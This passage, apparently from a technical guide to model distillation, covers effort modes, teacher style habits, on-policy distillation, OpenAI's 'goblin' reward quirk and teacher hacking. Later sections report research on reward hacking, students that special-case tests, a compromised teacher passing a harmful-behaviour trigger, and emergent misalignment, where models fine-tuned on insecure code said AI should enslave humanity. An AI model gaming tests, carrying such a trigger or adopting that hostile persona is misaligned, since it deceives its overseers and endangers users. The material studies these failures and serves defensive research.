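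An early paper, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), found evidence to the contrary. Students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces and often learned more from shorter, simpler ones. To address this, the paper mixed long and short examples. A short trace can be easy to follow because the problem needs few steps, or hard to follow because the teacher left steps out. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to what a small student can learn, and the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

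The limit may also have moved since then. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same data, and the two students reached nearly the same accuracy at high effort. Both were capable reasoning models before this training, so the result doesn't show how much a small student without that preparation would gain.

NVIDIA favoured long but concise reasoning traces for Nemotron 3.5 Super. It removed reasoning responses of fewer than 5,000 tokens to keep examples with well-developed, multi-step reasoning. Super's main reasoning teacher, Kimi K3, wrote more concisely than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the teacher for the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ultra's reasoning performance mostly stopped improving after one pass through the DeepSeek traces, while Super's kept improving over several passes through the Kimi traces. NVIDIA hypothesises that a smaller student needs to see dense reasoning more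 often to absorb it. But the two models had different teachers, and Ultra is more than four times the size of Super, so either difference could be the cause. A company that copies the 5,000-token rule should exempt any low-effort traces it wants for teaching effort modes, since the rule would remove most of them.

Students can also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning traces without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, six students fine-tuned on its output, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each student that had not been trained on the teacher's traces. The tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday causal judgements. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall, but the length of their reasoning on a problem was less closely related to the time people took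 to solve it. The average correlation between the two was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the counterparts and 0.34 for the students.

Hu and colleagues also report that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their counterparts, which they interpret as a fixed multiplier at every difficulty. The correlations are better evidence that the students lost the adjustment to difficulty, because the multiplier is an average and can't show that every trace grew by the same factor. Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a model needs. The students' average accuracy did rise, from 85.7% to 90.0%.

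All of R1's traces came from one model without separate effort modes. Adding low-effort traces for easy prompts might help a student respond briefly to them, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Teaching the student its own effort modes

To give the student effort modes, the developer adds the setting to the student's prompt and pairs it with traces that the teacher wrote at the corresponding effort. The loss becomes

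$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(z, a \mid s, m),$$

and the student learns a different distribution for each value of $m$. In Du and colleagues' experiments, this produced clearly separate modes. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on all of the data together, it scored 32.3% at low effort, 55.1% at medium and 71.4% at high on the Harvard–MIT problems without Python. Before fine-tuning it had scored 57.3% in its default mode, so low effort now gave users a much less accurate model than the one they had started with. With Python, the low-effort score was 59.1%.

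Effort modes can also become less distinct during training. Only about 43,000 of the 7.5 million traces were 64,000 tokens or longer, so training on everything with room for 128,000 tokens wasted a lot of computation. Du and colleagues therefore sorted the traces by length and trained in four stages, from traces of up to 16,000 tokens to traces of up to 128,000, which made training two to three times faster. But low- and medium-effort traces are rarely long enough for the last stage, so it contained almost only high-effort traces. The student's low and medium modes then began to produce longer and longer traces, which made the modes harder to tell apart. Overall accuracy could still rise, so someone watching only the scores might have missed the problem.

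This probably happens because all modes share the same weights. If every example in a stage contains long reasoning, training makes long reasoning more likely in general, and no example teaches the student to reason briefly when given the low label. To counter this, Du and colleagues included a small proportion of low- and medium-effort traces in the last stage. In the run they report, training in stages gave 32.3%, 52.2% and 68.8% for the three modes, close to the results of training on all the data together. The company should measure the student's trace length as well as its accuracy in each mode throughout training.

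Nemotron 3 Super learned its low-effort mode from far fewer examples. NVIDIA generated them with gpt-oss-120b's low-effort mode, covering mathematics, science questions and instruction following. They made up 2% of more than 7 million fine-tuning samples, or about 140,000 examples.

Their influence depends on how the training program averages the loss. Let $J_c$ be the number of target tokens in conversation $c$, $\ell_{c,j}$ the loss on token $j$, and $B$ the set of conversations in a batch. NVIDIA used two averages, one after the other:

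$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in B} \sum_{j} \ell_{c,j}}{\sum_{c \in B} J_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{c \in B} \frac{1}{J_c} \sum_{j} \ell_{c,j}.$$

Suppose low-effort examples make up 2% of the samples and have 1,000 target tokens each, while all others have 20,000. They then account for 0.1% of the weight in the token average and 2% in the sample average. NVIDIA switched to the sample average in a second stage because single-stage training had damaged performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs.

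NVIDIA then refined the mode with reinforcement learning. It marked 2% of the prompts, and later 1%, as low effort and based their reward on both correctness and the number of tokens. The low-effort mode improved on a wide range of benchmarks, even though these prompts covered only mathematics, science questions and, at first, competitive programming.

NVIDIA used a similar recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super's medium-effort mode. It introduced the mode by fine-tuning on Kimi K3's low-effort output, then refined it through reinforcement learning with about 4% of the prompts in that mode. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of general-ability benchmarks, the medium mode used about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the regular mode, and its accuracy was about 9% lower. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether that means nine percentage points or 9% of the regular score. These figures were measured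 after both kinds of training, so they don't show how much of the token saving came from the teacher's traces and how much from the reward for shorter answers.

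## Teacher idiosyncrasies: reasoning style and verbal habits

When two teachers each write a correct `dedupe`, one might name its set `seen` and add no comments, while the other opens with "Certainly!" and explains every line. An *idiosyncrasy* is a regularity in a teacher's output that the task does not require. As explained earlier, validation does not remove these habits from the targets, so the student learns them along with the task. Many affect only how the student's answers read, but others change how it works through a problem and can make it lose abilities it already had.

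### Telling models apart by their text

The accuracy with which a classifier can identify the model that wrote a text is a rough measure of idiosyncrasy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

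For two models with output distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$, the best accuracy any classifier can reach on equal numbers of texts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_t \left| q_1(t) - q_2(t) \right|.$$

The best possible accuracy at telling two models' text apart is 50% if their distributions are the same and 100% if they never write the same text. High accuracy doesn't mean the difference matters. If two models were identical except that one always began with "Certainly!", a classifier could separate them every time.

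To find out where the differences lie, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy on five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
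| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier can tell which model wrote most answers from word choice alone. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier still did well on paraphrased and translated answers, where many of these words had been replaced, so the models must also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. Paraphrasing fine-tuning targets to remove the teacher's style will therefore probably leave much of it in place.

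Sun and colleagues also tested whether students inherit these patterns. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier told these students apart 98.9% of the time. Together, the two results are good evidence that students take on their teacher's habits and lose many of their own. The second result alone shows only that different teachers produce different students.

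Students can differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) fine-tuned the same small model three times on the Alpaca data, changing only the order of the examples. A classifier identified which copy had written a text about 40% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The result was similar when they started from three separately pretrained models and kept the order fixed. These differences are small, and in the pretraining experiments they were mostly in word frequencies. So telling two students apart slightly better than chance isn't evidence that they had different teachers, but an accuracy of 98.9% is far higher than data order can explain.

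Outsiders can sometimes identify a student model's teacher from the student's output. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried this with summaries, answers to questions and replies to instructions. Counting shared phrases was unreliable. Sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better because students tended to use the same sequences as their teachers. The method assumes that the teacher is on a known list of candidates.

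### Worse at mathematics after everyday chat

*Off-model fine-tuning* is supervised training on text that a different model wrote. In 2026, researchers tested how it affects skills that the training data doesn't cover. Their students included Qwen models of several sizes, Llama 70B and DeepSeek, and their teachers ranged from Llama 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used low-rank adapters to train each student on a teacher's replies to Alpaca's everyday prompts, then tested it on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

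The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, which consists of competition problems. The size of the loss varied a lot between pairs of models, and on MATH-500 it was larger for harder problems. The training seems to have damaged reasoning more than knowledge, since an olympiad problem takes a long chain of reasoning and an MMLU answer is a single token. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the Alpaca prompts made no difference.

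The researchers considered four explanations. The simplest is that a student becomes weaker by imitating a weaker teacher. Weak teachers did tend to do more damage, but Qwen students also got worse after training on the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A regression of performance loss on the ability gap still predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally strong.

The damage correlated only weakly with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model and is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat replies, yet training on them did much less harm. These results are evidence against another possible explanation, that surprising text changes the weights erratically.

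The third explanation is that the training acts like random noise in the weights, which should harm the student in every context. To test this, the researchers trained the student on equal parts of its own replies, labeled "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's replies, labeled "mode B". Afterwards the student was worse only when the prompt contained the mode B label, so it still had its original ability.

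The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it has never learned to use well. They use "reasoning style" to mean the habitual phrases, steps, checks and notation a model uses to solve problems. Qwen models, for example, normally show their working in mathematical notation with headings and lists. They stopped doing this after training on Llama 8B's replies, even on mathematics problems.

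The best evidence for this is that the damage is easy to reverse. The student usually regained most of its score after a small amount of training on chat replies it had written before it was trained on the teacher's outputs. Those replies were unrelated to the benchmarks, and so few examples are very unlikely to have retaught olympiad mathematics. Starting a Qwen student's answer with a passage written by the original Qwen also helped, and the same passage helped Llama models less.

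Two other tests give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reasoning models lost less when they were trained on replies without reasoning traces and then reasoned as usual at test time. In the second test, the researchers put ten of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training and removed them for testing, so that the prompt could account for the style and the student wouldn't have to learn it. This helped Qwen 235B and DeepSeek but helped Llama 70B and Qwen 4B less. Putting Qwen's own replies in the prompt didn't help any student.

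Students trained on their own answers, rewritten in the voice of a pirate, lost little or no performance except on IFEval, which directly penalises such a voice. Odd wording therefore isn't enough to cause the damage. The harmful part of a teacher's style is probably the order of steps, the amount of working, or the checks. Length could account for some of the damage, since a student that has learned to answer everyday questions briefly may also shorten its mathematical working. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate these causes.

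The recovery wasn't always complete. With 64 attempts per olympiad problem, the gap between a damaged student and the original narrowed but did not close, and reinforcement learning only sometimes restored the scores. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using adapters, Qwen students still recovered fully, but Llama 70B did not.

The company's easiest precaution is to mix the student's own replies to general prompts into the training data, or to train on them last. When Qi and Wang fine-tuned on corrected failures, they needed similar examples to avoid losing other skills. The company should also test the student on long problems outside its task, because a short multiple-choice test would miss this kind of damage.

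### Matching the teacher to the student

If style matters this much, the strongest teacher may not be the best one. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven teachers and five students, all base models. Each teacher wrote reasoning traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained separately on each teacher's traces. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole process three times and averaged the scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The table shows some of the pairs, with teachers ordered by their own accuracy.

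| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen3-14B | Student: Llama 3.1 8B | Student: Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

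The smallest student learned most from Qwen3-8B, even though that teacher scored almost nine points lower than DeepSeek-R1. For two of these three students, a teacher with 4 billion parameters was at least as good as one with 671 billion. Traces from gpt-oss-120b worked poorly for all three, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar patterns of reasoning.

To predict a good match without training every pair, they looked at how the student rates each token of a trace before training. The token's *surprisal* is $-\log p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})$, the same quantity as its contribution to the fine-tuning loss. Its rank $r_j$ is its position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted by probability, so the likeliest token has rank 1. The *rank-surprisal ratio* of a trace is

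$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_j \min(r_j, 100)}{\sum_j -\log p_\theta(t_j \mid s, t_{<j})},$$

and a lower value predicts better learning. Consider three single tokens. One has a probability of 0.9 and rank 1, which gives $1/0.105 = 9.5$. The student would have written it anyway and learns little from it. Another has a probability of 0.001 and rank 60, which gives $60/6.9 = 8.7$, and is too far from anything the student would write. A token with a probability of 0.15 and rank 2 gives only $2/1.9 = 1.1$. It is new enough to teach something but was already the student's second choice.

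Across the eleven teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with a student's final score averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy. When Yang and colleagues used the ratio to pick one trace per problem from 33 candidates, Qwen3-14B scored 78.6%, compared with 70.2% with random picks and 77.4% with its best single teacher.

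The ratio takes little compute, and 200 traces per teacher were enough for a useful estimate. It needs the student's weights but not the teacher's probabilities, so it works with a closed teacher if the provider returns the trace. But eleven teachers is a small sample for a correlation, and the average correlation fell to 0.70 when ranks were capped at 50 instead of 100. The traces covered only mathematics problems, and Yang and colleagues have not yet tried the ratio on code.

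Du and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, seems to contradict the result for gpt-oss-120b, because their student learned much more from that model's traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. But they used 264,000 checked solutions instead of 5,000 unchecked ones, and their student could already reason. An unfamiliar style may be worth learning when there is enough data to learn it, though neither experiment tests this.

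In VeruSyn, the pipeline for verified Rust programs, however, a stronger teacher helped greatly, with a result of 39% against 15% for a weaker one. The two findings are compatible if a teacher must first be able to do the task. Every teacher in Yang and colleagues' study scored at least 71% on the benchmarks, so all of them had something to teach. A teacher that rarely completes a proof has much less to offer, even if its style suits the student.

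A teacher can also suit one part of a task and not another. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter students to summarise and label news articles, using only the teachers' final answers. Students taught by a reasoning model recovered 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained model and the teacher. Those taught by an ordinary chat model, the same size as the reasoning model, summarised no better than before training. But on 22 very short articles, the chat model's students invented fewer details. That sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and models did all the grading.

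### Letting the student write part of the target

A company can split the writing between teacher and student instead of searching for a teacher with the right style. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TESSY, in which the two models take turns within a single answer. The teacher writes the *capability tokens*, such as code, numbers and steps of the solution, and the student writes the *style tokens*, such as "Okay, let's see" and "Alternatively, here's an idea".

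The student first writes up to 20 tokens. A small model then finds the point where the text turns from style to substance, and the program deletes everything after it. The teacher continues from there for up to 20 tokens, and a second small model cuts its text where style begins again. This repeats until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer. To train the two small models, Huang and colleagues had the teacher mark the style passages in 100,000 segments of reasoning from each model.

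They tested TESSY with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, which could already reason, as the student. The data came from 80,000 competition programming prompts, and the table compares several ways of dividing the work.

| How the training answers were written | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
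| Teacher wrote everything | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| Teacher wrote the trace, student the answer | 47.9 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 69.1 |
| Student wrote the trace, teacher the answer | 35.3 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| Student wrote five answers, teacher picked one | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 66.8 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

Imitating the stronger model made the student worse at the task in the training data. TESSY improved the student on all three coding benchmarks shown, even though the teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens. The benefit depended on how much the models' styles differed. Compared with targets written by the teacher alone, TESSY added 16.8 points with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with a larger Qwen3 model.

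Style may not explain the whole gain. gpt-oss-120b tends to reason for longer than Qwen3-8B, and every student had a limit of 40,000 tokens in the tests. When Huang and colleagues compared the generated answers themselves on OJBench, TESSY beat the teacher by 11 points at that limit, but the teacher scored slightly higher once it had 64,000 tokens. A student that imitates the longer traces may therefore reach the token limit before finishing an answer more often.

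Reasoning style also can't easily explain the result when the student wrote the trace and the teacher wrote only the answer. This combination had the lowest score on LiveCodeBench v5, even though the student was trained on its own reasoning. Perhaps the teacher's programs didn't follow from that reasoning, and training on the pairs weakened the link between the student's reasoning and its answers.

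Style is also hard to separate from capability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge evidence that words such as "wait" help a model to reason, so a student that stops using its own equivalents may lose part of a reasoning method that worked. That would fit the off-model experiments, in which a seemingly cosmetic change lowered the student's mathematics scores.

TESSY also needs a teacher that will continue a half-written reasoning trace, which rules out closed models that hide their reasoning. The researchers who ran the off-model experiments suggest a simpler method, in which the student paraphrases the teacher's answers. Huang and colleagues tested a similar method as a baseline. The student was given the teacher's answer and wrote its own reasoning and solution. After training on the results, it scored 51.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, lower than before the training. Training a student on its own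 words can therefore still hurt it if it wrote them with the teacher's answer available.

### On-policy distillation

Another response is to have the student write its own answers during training instead of using stored ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary imitation to watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice rarely sees. In on-policy distillation, the novice plays and the teacher grades each move.

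The student writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $s$. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for the same preceding text, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, y_{<j}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid s, y_{<j})\big)\right],$$

the standard objective as given in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the divergence from teacher to student. Here the divergence runs from student to teacher, and is called *reverse* KL for this reason.

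The direction of the KL divergence determines which errors are penalised most. Suppose the teacher solves a task with a loop in 49.9% of its answers, with a dictionary in another 49.9%, and with a broken mixture of the two in 0.2%. One student always uses the dictionary. Another uses each of the three a third of the time. Under the divergence that ordinary fine-tuning minimises, the second student scores better, at 0.39, because the first never writes the loop and its divergence is infinite. Under reverse KL, the first student scores better, at 0.70 against 1.44, because reverse KL penalises answers that the teacher would rarely give. Reverse KL therefore lets a small student that can't reproduce everything its teacher does concentrate on doing one thing well.

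Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so *Muted Distillation* (2026) estimates it from the token the student actually wrote. That token receives a reward of

$$A_j = \log q(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}) - \log p_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}),$$

which is positive if the teacher considers the token likelier than the student does. In the `dedupe` example, suppose the student gives `set` a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.05. The reward is $-2.5$, and training makes `set` less likely at exactly the point where the student went wrong. Reinforcement learning with tests would give the whole function a single score.

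But the same formula also penalises differences in style. If the student opens with "Okay" 70% of the time and the teacher only 1% of the time, that word gets a reward of $-4.2$, which is worse than the reward for the faulty `set`. Unlike a student that imitates stored answers, this one never has to continue from text in an unfamiliar style, but it still moves towards the teacher's habits. A classifier like Sun and colleagues' could measure how far it moves if it were trained on texts from the teacher and the original student, then applied to students trained by each method.

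The teacher also has to be a good judge of text it would not have written. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had Qwen3-1.7B write several answers to each question and compared its correct and incorrect attempts. Under Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the incorrect attempt had the lower loss for 36% to 39% of prompts on two mathematics sets and for 60% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. The SuperGPQA figure rose to 66% with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. These losses are sums over tokens, so a wrong answer can have a low loss just because it is short. Still, a low loss does not prove that an answer is correct, and the company should keep running its tests on the student's answers.

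Like word-level matching, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which usually rules out a closed teacher. The company can't avoid this requirement by reweighting stored teacher answers. When Zhan and colleagues tried that, some of their loss estimates reached $10^{11}$.

Developers with access to their own teachers have adopted the method anyway. Besides the models named earlier, Qwen3 and GLM-5 used it or a close variant, according to Fu, Huang and colleagues. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's recipe with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. The method can still pass on hidden behaviour. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes students that picked up a trigger for harmful behaviour from a deliberately compromised teacher.

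### OpenAI's goblins

Verbal habits seldom affect benchmark scores, so a developer can miss them for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several of the company's models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed a few odd creatures in the model's metaphors and asked the colleagues looking into the complaints to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

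The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included instructions to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this, because OpenAI had also trained the personality through reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used the company's coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but using them was an easy way to sound playful.

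OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain goblins, and the model in turn writes more of them. Some of its outputs then become targets for later supervised fine-tuning. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

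A little arithmetic shows what each part of this loop contributes. Let $h$ be the share of outputs that contain the habit, and suppose selection keeps those outputs $g$ times as often as the others. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, its share $h'$ satisfies

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = g \cdot \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

With $g = 2$, a habit found in 1% of outputs reaches 24% after five rounds, while with $g = 1$ it stays at 1%. Imitation alone passes a habit on, but the habit becomes more common if any selection step favors it. For the company, this could happen if a judging model gives higher scores to outputs that use a certain phrase.

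OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and mentions of the creatures dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

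The creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could have passed the habit from one model to the next, but finding them there doesn't show how much of the habit came from that data. Mentions had already spread to ordinary prompts during reinforcement learning, so the habit might have persisted without any reused outputs. To measure the data's contribution, OpenAI would have to train one copy of the model on the original data and another on the same data without the creature examples. Its account doesn't include this comparison.

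OpenAI found this habit because someone happened to notice the word. A systematic check for other habits would compare word frequencies in the teacher's targets with those in other models' answers to the same prompts. Sun and colleagues did this with a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of words. It identified the source of 85.5% of answers, and its weights gave a ranked list of each model's most characteristic phrases. Someone still has to read the examples before deleting them, because a filter would also remove legitimate uses of a word, such as "frog".

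### Teacher hacking

Copying a teacher's habits is different from exploiting its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to raise its reward in ways that make its answers worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* investigates whether something similar happens when a student imitates a teacher. The teacher's output only approximates good text, so a student could move closer to the teacher while moving further from good text.

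Normally nobody can measure this, because the ideal distribution is unknown. The experiments therefore use three models. An *oracle* model defines the correct distribution, the teacher learns from the oracle, and the student learns from the teacher. The researchers can then measure the student's distance from both the oracle and the teacher.

Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. Generating new answers during training largely prevented it, which the researchers attribute mainly to the diversity of the data. Using a wider range of prompts in a fixed dataset also helped. The researchers could detect hacking from the training curve, which normally improves along a steady power law but departed from it when hacking began.

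A company with a fixed budget should therefore prefer new specifications to more passes over the old ones. It has no oracle, but tests written by people can partly substitute for one. If the student's loss on unseen teacher answers keeps falling while its pass rate on those tests gets worse, the student is probably learning the teacher's flaws. More prompts won't remove a habit that the teacher shows on every prompt, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly will have that habit too.

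## Bad behaviour visible in the training examples

Some faults in a target are plainly harmful, and a careful reader could find them. The code may have a security hole, special-case a test, or come with a false claim that it works. If a few hundred of the company's targets resemble the `dedupe` function that returned the expected list for `[3, 1, 3, 2]` but lost the order of other lists, the student will learn to special-case tests. Experiments since 2025 suggest that it may also misbehave on requests that have nothing to do with code.

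### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about the vulnerability.

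According to Nature Asia's Japanese notice of the journal version, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile), such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues named this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

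Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The educational control had the same targets as the main experiment, so the difference must come from the prompts. They propose that insecure code implies a malicious author when it answers an ordinary request, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

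Later tests showed that the educational prompts had not fully removed the effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate in the same test was only 0.3%. The researchers call misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data *conditional misalignment*.

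Data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment, but this may be because the grading set aside absurd replies, which were more common after training on obviously wrong answers.

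The same OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest influence was one they labelled a "toxic persona". Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This supports the idea that the student learns what sort of character would write the targets as well as how to write them.

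The answers in all these datasets were deliberately bad. Most false acceptances are unintentional mistakes, and these experiments don't show whether those have the same effect. The earlier experiments that trained students on failing programs don't show this either, because they measured only coding scores.

### Which students are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard on both seeds. Three more models met it on one seed, and seven met it on neither. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation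 of 0.67 between size and effect. Consistent with this, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in four large models, including Qwen3.5-397B.

Small students can also become misaligned. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. The type of data also matters within one model family. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), insecure code had no measurable effect on Qwen2.5, while bad medical advice produced 21.7% misaligned answers, risky financial advice 13.9%, and dangerous advice on extreme sports 6.4%. The sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of the four datasets, so the company can't judge the risk by how bad the examples look.

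Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its alignment fell. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early kept 93% of the task performance on average. But the task in these runs was writing insecure code, so a student stopped early still has the fault the company wants to avoid. Stopping early also didn't always remove the misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

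### How many bad examples it takes

A company's dataset will usually contain a small share of bad targets among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of such mixtures by combining insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The students looked safe on the usual questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

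They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, which made the context resemble the training data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

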